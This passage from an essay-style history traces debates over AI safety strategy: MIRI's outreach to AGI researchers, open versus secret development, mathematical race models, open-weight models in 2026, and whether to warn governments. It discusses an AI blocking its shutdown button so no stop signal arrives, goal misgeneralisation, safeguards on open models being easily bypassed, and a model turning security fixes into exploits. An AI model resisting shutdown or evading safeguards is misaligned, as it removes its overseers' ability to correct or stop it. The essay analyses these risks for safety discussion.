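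Muehlhauser described the private approach in a June 2012 post, *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*. The institute would talk to highly competent researchers whose work might lead to AGI, and write papers that explained the basic argument to them. He named Josh Tenenbaum, who built computer models of how people learn; Shane Legg of DeepMind; and Henry Markram, who was trying to simulate the brain. The institute was also studying what had led some scientists to change course out of fear of the results of their work. Its examples included Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project before the end of the war, and Paul Berg, who joined a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA before anyone knew how dangerous it was.

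These two cases suggest different goals for outreach. The Manhattan Project finished the bomb without Rotblat. A moratorium can delay a whole line of research only if nearly everyone who could do the work observes it, and private conversations with three researchers fell far short of that level of participation.

One commenter liked the plan because Google seemed much more likely than the institute to build a powerful AI. Another feared that the institute would make safety look like a subject for cranks, because an expert who found mistakes in Yudkowsky's confident writing on quantum mechanics, for example, would trust him less about AI. Someone else said that organisations take advice from their customers more readily than from their competitors. This was awkward for a group that was also considering building an AGI, since a developer could take its warnings as an attempt to slow down a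 rival.

### The value of a convinced researcher

Two or so participants in a summer camp run by the institute's circle tried to put a number on outreach, and one of them published the result around the middle of 2011 as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. They assumed that one researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, would make the crucial discovery, and that humanity would survive if that researcher took safety seriously. They guessed that AI posed a 10 per cent risk, that a hundred good papers in the right journals would convince 30 per cent of researchers, and that each paper would cost $100,000:

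- cost: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
- reduction in risk: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03
- reduction per dollar: 0.03 ÷ 10,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁹

With seven billion people alive, that comes to about 21 expected lives saved per dollar. (The post mistakenly gives "a little over two".) The writer was suspicious of such a large number, but couldn't find anything that would reduce it a thousandfold.

Yudkowsky objected to the assumption that a researcher who cares about safety will build a safe AI. Friendly AI might need completely different methods, he argued, and the person who would have built an unsafe AGI might not be good enough to use them. He wrote that "all academic persuasion does is buy time", because it could at most make that person stop, and the next researcher in line would then destroy the world a little later.

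How much persuasion would delay AGI depends on how discoveries happen. If they come by chance, at a rate proportional to the number of people looking, and 30 per cent of those people stop, the average wait grows by about 43 per cent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Twenty years would become almost twenty-nine, giving researchers much more time to work on Friendly AI. If several teams are advancing together, a few months apart, persuading the leading team to stop delays AGI by only those few months.

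Another participant pointed out that careful researchers would be slower. If they worked at half speed, the convinced 30 per cent would have only about an 18 per cent chance of finishing first. The same person thought the model's assumptions also made the institute's own plan look too promising, since a small team building a Friendly AI could, like any other team, be too slow or fail to make its AI safe.

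The best reply to Yudkowsky was that convinced researchers might stop their AGI work and help with Friendly AI instead. Universities already paid many clever people, far more than the institute would ever employ, to work on whatever interested them. If some of them took up Friendly AI, the problem was much more likely to be solved in time. The post's writer also expected a developer who took safety seriously to hand the whole project over to experts on Friendliness, rather than just spend a few extra days on checks before switching on an AI, so somebody had to train those experts.

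Getting the papers to AI developers was also difficult. One member of the camp group noted that writers on AI risk had published in philosophy journals, while the editors of machine-learning journals defined their subject more narrowly. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), for instance, appeared in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, where few people building AI would have seen it.

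### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt to argue about what the institute, by then called MIRI, should be doing. Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral biophysics researcher there. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript the following January.

Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should think mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing public goods, meaning results that anyone could use. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to an AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, with results that would make its AI safe. He didn't think the project had to be MIRI's, but its members would need to have shown far more concern for safety from the beginning than any existing AI project did. He was therefore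 looking mainly for people to do research rather than people who could influence other projects.

Steinhardt thought there was a trade-off between technical safety work and outreach. The more technical work people do on safety, the later a developer can add it to a system. If safety has to be there from the start, people need to do less technical work but much more outreach, because someone has to convince the developers before they begin. Yudkowsky's position therefore made early persuasion more important, unless MIRI or a close ally was going to build the AI.

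Amodei asked how much of an AI had to be designed for Friendliness from the start. Suppose Google had used statistical methods that nobody fully understood to build a vision system about as good as the human one. Would Yudkowsky put it into a Friendly AI? Yudkowsky said he would, provided that the learning algorithm was reasonably well understood and the system only recognised things. He was nervous about parts that chose actions, and much more nervous about parts that changed the AI itself. He thought a Friendly AI could use parts from a careless project, but he didn't think anyone could add Friendliness to that project's finished AI.

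His main reason was that tests on a weak system are poor evidence of how a powerful one will behave. Suppose an AI that aims to produce smiles has made people happy ten thousand times, because that was the only way it could make them smile. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it fills the universe with those instead. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, since an AI with such a brittle goal would probably have failed at ordinary tasks long before. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would fully understand the difference between happy people and smiling faces, and that the programmers would be the ones mistaken, because they had never known what its goal was.

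Developers need less persuading if unsafe systems mostly don't work, as Amodei suggested, because companies will then fix many of the faults to have something to sell. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but saw no reason why an unsafe one couldn't work too.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt came closest to locating their disagreement when they discussed transparency, meaning how well people can see what a system is doing and why. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. But he thought AI researchers first look for algorithms that work, then try to understand them if it isn't too hard. Steinhardt thought finding working algorithms and understanding them were more closely connected, because people have to understand a program to debug it. When Yudkowsky said neural networks had lost, Steinhardt replied that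 they were "the hottest thing around". Steinhardt was right, and MIRI would have had trouble choosing which researchers to persuade without knowing which methods were ahead.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also discussed the role of academics. Karnofsky thought the Friendly AI problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and that it needed to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant people working on it independently. Yudkowsky said he would like this much better if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody having learned to build an AGI five years earlier.

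He also doubted that academics would do the work well. People who proposed designs for Friendly AI didn't try to break them, as a computer security expert would. Karnofsky thought this was because they had never taken the problem seriously, and that if they worked on it properly they would criticise their own ideas as scientists normally do. He admitted that nobody could test this at the time. Almost no academics had worked on Friendly AI, so the poor quality of their casual suggestions was weak evidence about what they could do after a few years of work on it.

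Muehlhauser was puzzled by the argument, because engaging academics was already a large part of his job. MIRI's January 2014 summary of the disagreements, which all five participants approved, shows that they differed more about how easily people would respond. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to act on a safety issue. Amodei mentioned that NASA took asteroids seriously despite a risk of roughly one in ten million a year. Yudkowsky replied that asteroids are much easier to understand than AI. His own comparison was with the Foresight Institute, which had tried to engage academics on the dangers of nanotechnology and, in his view, had failed.

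They also disagreed about how much of a problem MIRI had to solve before others could take it up. Amodei thought MIRI only had to explain in plain English what the problem was and why it mattered, since academics are trained to do the rest. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to do 50 to 80 per cent of the work first. This was why he valued the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in mathematical logic that arises when a system that relies on proofs has to trust a successor that reasons in the same way. He didn't think it was a major obstacle to AI, and it might never come up in practice, but it was precise enough for other people to start on.

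The last part of the meeting in effect tested the two views. Yudkowsky described an AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible and can rewrite itself, and asked for a design that would still let people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input every thousand steps and stops if it reads a one. Yudkowsky said this was only a property of the machine the AI ran on, and that the AI would build a new machine without it. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that builds the highest stack it can while always obeying the signal to stop. Yudkowsky pointed out that such an AI could obey every signal it received and still block the button with its hand so that no signal arrived. Steinhardt agreed, and said the hard version depended on other problems that people should solve first.

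Steinhardt, a capable and sympathetic computer scientist, needed several rounds of discussion with Yudkowsky to understand the problem, and a page of plain English might well have failed to explain it to him. But he understood it in one afternoon, before anyone had solved half of it.

### Talking to people who think AGI is far away

*01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy* (2014) returned to the question of how to approach AI researchers. Muehlhauser's experience was like Tallinn's. Researchers would say human-level AI was 300 years away, and it would turn out they had never studied the question. Steinhardt thought it was reasonable that they hadn't, because an academic would work on much the same problems whether AI was 30 years away or 100. If so, learning more about the future of AI wouldn't have changed their work.

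Steinhardt recommended starting with what researchers already accepted, which was that badly engineered software causes harm and that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. Researchers could then work on specifying precisely what such a system should and shouldn't do, a recognised and very hard problem, without having to believe in a self-improving superintelligence. Steinhardt didn't accept everything MIRI said about superintelligence either, but still considered the safety problem very important.

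Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along these lines, about "trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people disliked the approach because they expected it to attract researchers to work that was hardly worth doing. Experience at MIRI's workshops partly supported this concern. Participants who treated MIRI's problems as interesting mathematics could spend all day on something close to what it needed and produce nothing it could use. Most of the progress came from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result. Muehlhauser therefore had to make researchers care about Friendly AI itself, and about MIRI's particular approach to it. Steinhardt didn't think decision theory was relevant, so he couldn't tell Muehlhauser how to convince researchers that it was.

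## The case for developing AGI in the open

If the Singularity Institute built AGI in private, or persuaded a company to build it more carefully, everyone else would have to trust a small group whose work they couldn't inspect. Supporters of open development thought nobody deserved that much trust. They wanted AGI developers to publish their designs and code, as the programmers of the Linux operating system do.

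### Hibbard's argument from democracy

Bill Hibbard, who wrote scientific visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the political case for open development at the first AGI conference in 2008. *Open Source AI* argues that people should worry about a small group using AI to rule everyone else, as well as about AI turning against humanity. Hibbard expected superintelligent machines to do every job better than people could. The machines' owners would become very rich, while most people would have no way to earn a living. People would also be able to buy extra intelligence, and those who couldn't afford it would no longer understand the political arguments that decided their future.

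Hibbard based his remedy on how societies deal with officials and company directors, who make decisions on behalf of others and may be tempted to serve themselves. The people they represent therefore need to see what they are doing. Hibbard argued that anyone who designs a superhuman AI, or controls the resources for one, is in effect acting for all of humanity, and he wanted the law to start recognising this. Developers would then have to be transparent to prevent corruption, which included publishing the design.

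Publishing an AI's design doesn't by itself give the public control over it, because voters who have read the code still need a government to make the developer change it. Hibbard therefore found the Singularity Institute's position puzzling, since Yudkowsky insisted that AI needed strict design rules to avoid disaster but had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion. Hibbard asked how anyone would enforce the rules without governments, and whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. In his chapter on AI risk, published the same year, Yudkowsky came close to saying yes to the second question, because he relied on the first Friendly AI to stop any later hostile one. Such an AI could enforce the rules without a government, but the public would have even less control over it than over a company.

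Hibbard also doubted that the institute could prove its design safe. Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world, and Yudkowsky had replied that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard answered that intentions have to exist in some physical machine, so a proof about them is also a proof about the physical world. This objection is weak, because a computer chip is much more predictable than the world outside it. His better argument, which applies even if such proofs are possible, was that mathematicians often make mistakes in proofs, and other people find them after publication. Somebody also has to check that the actual program meets the conditions the proof assumes, and a large community would do this better than a small team.

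He accepted that humanity had arguably benefited from secrecy about nuclear and biological weapons, but didn't think the comparison held for AI. A ruling group had good reason not to use such weapons, because it would destroy productive capacity and lose its legitimacy if it did. A group that used AI selfishly would become more powerful, and could use the AI to stop anyone else from building their own.

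The obvious danger was that malicious or incompetent people would use the published design. Hibbard answered that well-meaning and competent people would build better AIs, which would restrain the harmful ones. He expected gradual progress up to the human level, and thought years or even decades might pass before any intelligence explosion, because a new mind would have to learn by interacting with the world. He thought this would give democratic governments, which had more resources than anyone else, time to use them. If Yudkowsky was right about a hard takeoff, this defence would fail, since the first careless team to run the design might leave nobody time to respond.

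Hibbard's own evidence was his experience with Vis5D, a visualisation program he made open source in 1989. None of his fears came true, and people were more generous than he had expected. He called this anecdotal, and it's weak evidence about AGI because nobody could do much harm with Vis5D.

### More readers and fewer monopolies

Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source OpenCog project, and his colleague Joel Pitt made a more cautious case. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought that nobody could guarantee that an AGI would be Friendly, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They suggested teaching it ethics through long interaction with people, keeping its early self-improvement slow, and creating a community of AGIs that could restrain one another. (They admitted that such a community would offer no protection if one member suddenly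 became far more intelligent than the rest.)

They thought open development was probably safer, though they couldn't show this rigorously. They distrusted "self-appointed elite groups", even sincere ones, and pointed out that a closed project has security problems of its own. Outsiders can seize it by force, somebody can subvert its leaders, and a member can defect and take the knowledge with them. If a secret design is likely to leak, as Dai also feared, a thief may get a copy before honest critics do.

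Goertzel and Pitt also relied on a saying among open-source programmers, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". A closed project rarely gets as much criticism as a public one, and outside theorists can't find flaws in a design they have never seen. LessWrong members who favoured openness drew a comparison with cryptography, as Dai later did.

This is a strong argument for outside review, but cryptographers have advantages that AGI developers lack. A published cipher is safe to use because an attacker who knows the method still doesn't know the user's secret key. An AGI has no equivalent protection, so anyone with the program and enough computers could run it. Cryptographers can also spend years attacking a new cipher before banks rely on it, while somebody could run a published AGI the day it appeared.

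Goertzel and Pitt conceded that terrorists might copy an open project and develop it in private. They noted that much dangerous knowledge was already public and that terrorist groups made little use of it, apparently because their members can rarely turn cutting-edge research into working technology. They admitted that nobody could say how much protection this lack of skill gave. It would probably give less with software than with weapons, since running a finished program takes much less skill than building a bomb from a textbook.

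Goertzel and Pitt also wanted serious work on AGI to start soon. They argued that the same ideas would lead to AGI faster with better computers and programming tools, so an early start would give people more time to develop an ethical theory alongside the technology. If everyone waited, a team with little interest in ethics could later use powerful hardware to rush ahead. Yudkowsky shared this worry about hardware but wanted the theory first. A practical weakness of Goertzel and Pitt's plan was that somebody had to do the ethical work while AGI progress was still slow, and they themselves complained that funders and researchers were paying little attention to it. If that continued, an early start would just give later, hastier teams more published ideas to use.

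Supporters of openness on LessWrong were often more worried about monopoly than about bugs. They feared that one organisation with dubious values would get far ahead of everyone else, and thought secrecy made this more likely. One prolific commenter gave the example of LibreOffice, an office program whose developers had feared that Oracle would mistreat users of the program they were working on, so they took the open code and continued under a new name. Users of a closed program can't do this. The same commenter argued that sharing code shows good intentions because the developer gives something up by doing it, so developers who share can recognise and help one another, while a secretive developer gets no help. Goertzel, Hibbard and a few others also made the case for transparent AI in *H+ Magazine*, with a petition for readers to sign.

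### Giving a copy to the careless

The main reply on LessWrong was that people who can inspect an AGI's code can also run it. In a secret project, one group decides when the AGI is safe enough to switch on, but once the code is public, every group with a copy makes that decision separately, so the hastiest group decides for everyone. If each of twenty groups independently has a 5 per cent chance of switching the AGI on too early, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

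Opponents also objected to the LibreOffice example because being able to make your own version protects you from having to use bad software, but doesn't stop somebody else from using an AI against you. The supporter of openness replied that a good AI of your own would be a defence, as it could anticipate attacks and help you resist them. That seems right if the two AIs are about equally capable, but much less so if one has had a week longer to improve itself.

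One opponent listed four things that would all have to be true for open code to keep any one group from dominating, and guessed at the probability of each:

- no AI suddenly becomes far more capable: 0.4
- no bad organisation combines the public code with secret improvements: 0.2
- the competing AIs remain in a stable balance of power: 0.05
- nobody can make an AI more powerful by making its goals less stable: 0.5

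If these are independent, the chance of all four is 0.002. The supporter thought even 0.2 was too high, since some organisations would certainly keep their code secret. But they said openness only had to make a corrupt winner less likely than secrecy did, not produce a perfect balance. The list doesn't include a probability for that.

Another opponent thought that openness by well-meaning developers would make things worse, since a secretive team could read everything they published and share nothing in return. One member suggested a compromise in which trusted people could study the code somewhere they couldn't copy it. The same member thought even this was risky, because the developer would have to reveal that it had an AGI and would become a target for spies.

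### Open about what?

These arguments mostly treated openness as a single choice. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) pointed out that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others. He considered how each kind of openness would affect whether advanced AI does what its designers intend and whether the people who control it use it for the common good. He expected almost any kind of openness to be beneficial in the near term, because it spreads useful technology, but he had concerns about openness in the last stage before superintelligence.

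Publishing science and source code worried him most. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their computers and data, so the race will be closer. Suppose the leading developer finishes its AI and needs another six months to design and test the controls. It can take that time if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only a month, it has to skip the work or let a less careful developer overtake it. It faces the same choice if the safe version of the AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

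Bostrom thought this was a much weaker reason for keeping early research secret, because the ideas would spread anyway before they became dangerous. A developer could therefore publish at first and stop later. But people wanted openness partly to prevent a monopoly, and a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't promised to share anything important. He thought much the same about publishing data, which also raised concerns about users' privacy.

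He considered openness about safety methods clearly good, as long as it didn't reveal too much about how to build the AI. That condition may exclude a lot, because much of the work on Friendly AI was dual-use.

Bostrom generally welcomed openness about a project's goals, values and governance. He thought it would help projects whose goals appealed to many people, and that competitors who expected to benefit from one another's success would have less reason to sacrifice safety to finish first.

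He had mixed feelings about openness about capabilities, meaning that developers disclose what their AI can do and how soon they expect it to improve. This information would help society prepare and help governments decide when to intervene, perhaps by taking over a project, but it might also make the race more dangerous.

Bostrom gave a better version of the argument for having many people review an AI. Developers find out quickly if their AI doesn't work, but they can wrongly believe it's safe for a long time. Outsiders are therefore likely to improve safety more than performance. They may also care more about safety, because they don't profit from the AI. This doesn't require developers to publish their code, and Bostrom wanted outside safety researchers to have access where it wouldn't disclose too much.

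He agreed that openness made it less likely that a small group would control the future. OpenAI had promised openness at its founding for this reason, though it later largely abandoned the promise. He was much less convinced that many AIs would keep one another under control. If developers all copied the same code, their AIs might all have the same flaw. He also noted that the existence of many competing humans had not protected the other human-like species that once shared the planet.

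Openness could sometimes even help a small group. Suppose an AGI requires three rare ideas. If everyone works in secret, a group ten times as large as another is about ten times as likely to find each idea, and so about a thousand times as likely to find all three. If people publish the first two, the larger group is only about ten times as likely to find the last. But if the ideas are public and computers are scarce, rich companies and governments have the advantage.

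### A model of the race

Bostrom's concern about close races came partly from a mathematical model he had published three years earlier with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. The model, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), has several teams competing to build the first AI.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

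A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if enmity is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Now suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability is greater by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival has two options:

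- let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the rival
- win by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which is worth slightly less than s − Δ

The rival will try to win if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader will therefore lose if its safety level is above Δ/e. Going below Δ/e would only increase the chance of disaster, since the leader is already winning. So it sets its safety level at Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

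With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.3, the rival could win with a level just below 0.1. The rival would then have almost a 10 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to the payoff of zero it gets if the leader wins.

With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can double its safety to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 because losing matters less to the rival. The chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The rival gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win, and slightly less than 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it competes, so it doesn't compete.

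Sharing code reduces the lead, which makes the leader less safe. If sharing also creates goodwill, as Hibbard and the LessWrong supporters expected, it reduces the enmity, which makes the leader safer. If both fall by half, to a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is still 0.2. Openness helps only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. This is a good reason to share goals and benefits before sharing code.

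### When it is dangerous to know your rivals

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and everyone knows everything. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
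| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has to assume that its chances are even, and it gains little by being slightly less careful. Once teams know their own capabilities, only weak teams take risks, because they expect to lose otherwise. The winner is therefore dangerous only if both teams are weak. When everybody's capabilities are public, two strong teams may find that they are almost level and both cut their precautions. As the maximum capability rises, such close contests become less common, but contests between two weak teams become rare much faster.

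As the last row shows, however, knowing about rivals is safer than knowing only about oneself when enmity and the maximum capability are both low. So even in the original model, publishing capabilities is not always harmful.

The result also assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck, so that a small lead improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. Teams then gain less by cutting precautions, and public information is safer than private information unless small leads are nearly decisive. In the case the paper plotted, private information became safer at the point where a performance lead of 0.2 would give about a 77 per cent chance of winning.

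Emery-Xu and colleagues found both effects in the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind and hurried to launch its own within four months. With long-range missiles, the problem was too little information. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind, and the country rapidly built more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Two cases aren't enough to show which effect is more common, but the second is a clear example of secrecy making a race worse.

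Another assumption is that each team chooses its level of safety only once. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one commenter objected that a lab's leaders might take many more precautions once they believed their current work was dangerous. If so, knowing its own progress could make a team safer.

In more recent models, companies can change course during the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, considered two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of the safety research. If the risk is high enough, each company can benefit from slowing down, provided it expects the other to respond to what it does. When companies can hide their latest systems until release, one can build up a large lead before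 the other reacts, so it's harder to keep both going slowly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) similarly finds that when the risk is high, companies want to stop only if their rivals stop, and that if they can't monitor one another well, each waits for the others to give up first.

These models fit the AI industry of 2026 better than a single choice does, since companies release new systems every few months and can react to one another. They are a good reason to disclose capabilities, especially those of unreleased systems, but not to publish code, which would also reduce the leader's advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which extends the 2013 model to competing countries, still finds that the pressure to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly equal. Companies may not disclose much voluntarily because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out,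 racing encourages secrecy.

### Open-weight models in 2026

By 2026 anybody could download AI systems only months behind the best ones on sale. Most of these are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. This is less than Hibbard wanted, because people can run and modify such a model but usually can't see how its developer made it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported on a count by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, of 16 notable open releases. None included the information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

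Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM and DeepSeek's models. In a May 2026 table, the research organisation Epoch AI listed the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as available only through the companies' own services. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also released weaker open-weight models. Meta, which did much to popularise open weights, did not release the weights of its 2026 model Muse Spark.

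How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. On hacking tasks, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

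The real gap is probably larger. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test data were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. This suggests some developers had tuned their models to the public tests. These comparisons also leave out companies' internal models, which are more capable than the ones they sell.

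The supporters of openness were right that it would make monopoly harder. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had open weights. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that Mozilla also found that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 had fallen in three years from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and credited open models with much of the drop. But closed companies took 96 per cent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. As Bostrom expected, computing power matters more when everybody has the software. Few people can run the largest open models themselves, since Mozilla's set-up for one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, needs at least 64 specialised chips.

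The opponents were right that careless and malicious people would get copies. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people could easily bypass the safeguards on open models and called the danger of misuse "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. More readers had found the bugs, as Goertzel and Pitt would have hoped, but because Firefox's code is public, an attacker could also use a downloaded model to study each fix before users had received it.

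There is less evidence that sharing creates goodwill. When Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard in July 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks took it as a sign that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In terms of the 2013 model, enmity apparently hadn't fallen even though the lead had shrunk. Bostrom's imaginary developer needed six months to make its AI safe. If the leading companies had all stopped for that long in 2026, an open-weight model four months behind and improving at the same rate would have overtaken their released models two months before the pause ended. But the followers may learn a good deal from the leaders' products, in which case a pause would slow them down too.

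## Whether to alert governments and the public

Hibbard expected democratic governments to keep AGI developers in check, but someone would first have to tell those governments and their voters what AGI might be able to do. Many people on LessWrong doubted that telling them was wise. This question is separate from whether to publish code, because a group can keep its designs private and still warn everybody about the danger.

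### The argument for a low profile

In July 2011, a German LessWrong member with a background in psychology asked in *Self-improving AGI* whether the community should say less in public. The writer thought outreach was fine for the time being, because most people took superintelligence for science fiction, so talking about it brought in recruits and money without provoking anyone. But the writer expected trouble in a decade or more, once robots and narrow AI had made the idea believable. The public would then discover that a few researchers were trying to build something more dangerous than a nuclear warhead, and had been saying for years that a mistake would kill everyone. The writer expected this discovery to make people hostile and preferred that they stay apathetic.

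The first readers weren't impressed, so the writer set out the reasoning in steps:

1. Does public opinion bind the people who build AGI, or may experts decide?
2. If it binds them, they have to explain AGI to the whole world, win over a majority, and wait if they lose. The writer was sure they would lose.
3. If it doesn't bind them, public opinion matters only because it can help or hinder, and they should inform people only if that helps.
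4. If secrecy helps more, they have to decide who may know what. The writer hadn't worked this out.

To support the second step, the writer cited polls in which about 40 per cent of Americans believed in creationism, only five points fewer than thirty years before. The writer argued that a small web forum therefore wasn't going to turn several billion people into careful reasoners about AI. One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures, that people will apparently believe almost anything if somebody keeps explaining how they would benefit. Another suggested that communities send representatives, since a few politicians would be easier to educate or bribe. The writer agreed that this would be easier, but thought elections reward persuasive people rather than rational ones.

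The steps leave out the possibility that the public would be right to refuse. The writer believed that most possible AGIs would "tear humanity to shreds" if their builders didn't know what they were doing, and in 2011 nobody did. As one commenter pointed out, it would be better for the public to hear about such a project and forbid it than for a group to botch it in obscurity.

The writer proposed a partly covert international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Many countries would back it, so none would have to fear it as a rival's weapon. Its members would say that they were building AI of roughly human ability and keep quiet about self-improvement. The writer recalled that people had dismissed claims that CERN's new particle collider might destroy the world, because enough scientists had reassured them. Unlike those scientists, who believed what they said, the AGI project's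 members would be giving assurances they knew to be false.

The most detailed reply argued, as open-source programmers often do, that more readers find more bugs, and added that secret teams can't warn one another about mistakes. If three teams each discover a different design that looks safe but isn't, each could still make the other two teams' mistakes. The same commenter thought a project that lied about its aims would lose the public's trust as soon as anyone suspected it, and that the post had already made its writer a liability to any future project, even an honest one. The writer accepted the first two points and added that the backlash would be "absolutely fatal" if a member leaked the truth. Some in the community would soon want insiders to pledge to leak it.

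Another commenter said that secrecy helps a project that is already right about everything and fully funded, because it keeps outsiders from interfering. Any other project needs the critics and donors that secrecy keeps away. But a mistaken project may be just as confident as a correct one, so its members can't use this rule to decide whether to keep it secret.

A few people welcomed the hostility that the writer feared, arguing that campaigners against AI would slow down careless groups and push companies to add safety features. One commenter argued that a public that obstructed every project alike would do more good than harm, because Friendly AI could still succeed after a thousand failed attempts, while a single unfriendly AI would be fatal. MIRI took a similar position twelve years later.

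The post's score stayed just above zero. A reader found it too undeveloped for the front page, and the writer moved it to the discussion section. Some readers objected mainly to the prose and others thought the subject wouldn't matter for a long time, so the low score doesn't show that readers opposed secrecy. One reader remarked that anybody who really believed in secrecy wouldn't have raised the subject on a public forum. The writer expected people to start taking AGI seriously in about thirty years, but it took less than half that because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

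### Governments could build it themselves

Although angry voters could stop an AGI project, a government could also start its own and keep it secret by law. An early LessWrong post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, predicted that the American military would at some point confiscate the leading project from "Google or Goldman Sachs", unless the military was already secretly ahead. It made exceptions for a takeoff that nobody saw coming, developers who stayed hidden, and developers who moved to a country where nobody could seize their work.

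In a footnote to *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers described asking cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent advanced AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it wouldn't, because holding back would only make it likelier that a foreign power got there first. By this reasoning, the government would see American AI as risky but Chinese AI as far worse. Cadets don't make policy, but nobody needs secret information to reason this way. Their answer is some evidence of how soldiers would react to a warning, because they gave it while discussing the danger.

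There was also a famous precedent in the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, which told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was working on one. Officials at first doubted the warning, and the government was slow to act. Muehlhauser collected passages on such episodes in the comments under *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013). One describes the first official meeting after the letter, at which the Army's representative answered a request for research money with a tirade. The warning later led to a crash programme, and the United States built the bomb, while Germany never came close. The warning never produced an agreement not to build the bomb.

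Some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down, and others replied that rival countries would defeat such regulation, much as they had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009) looked for considerations that set AI apart from the nuclear case, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed them.

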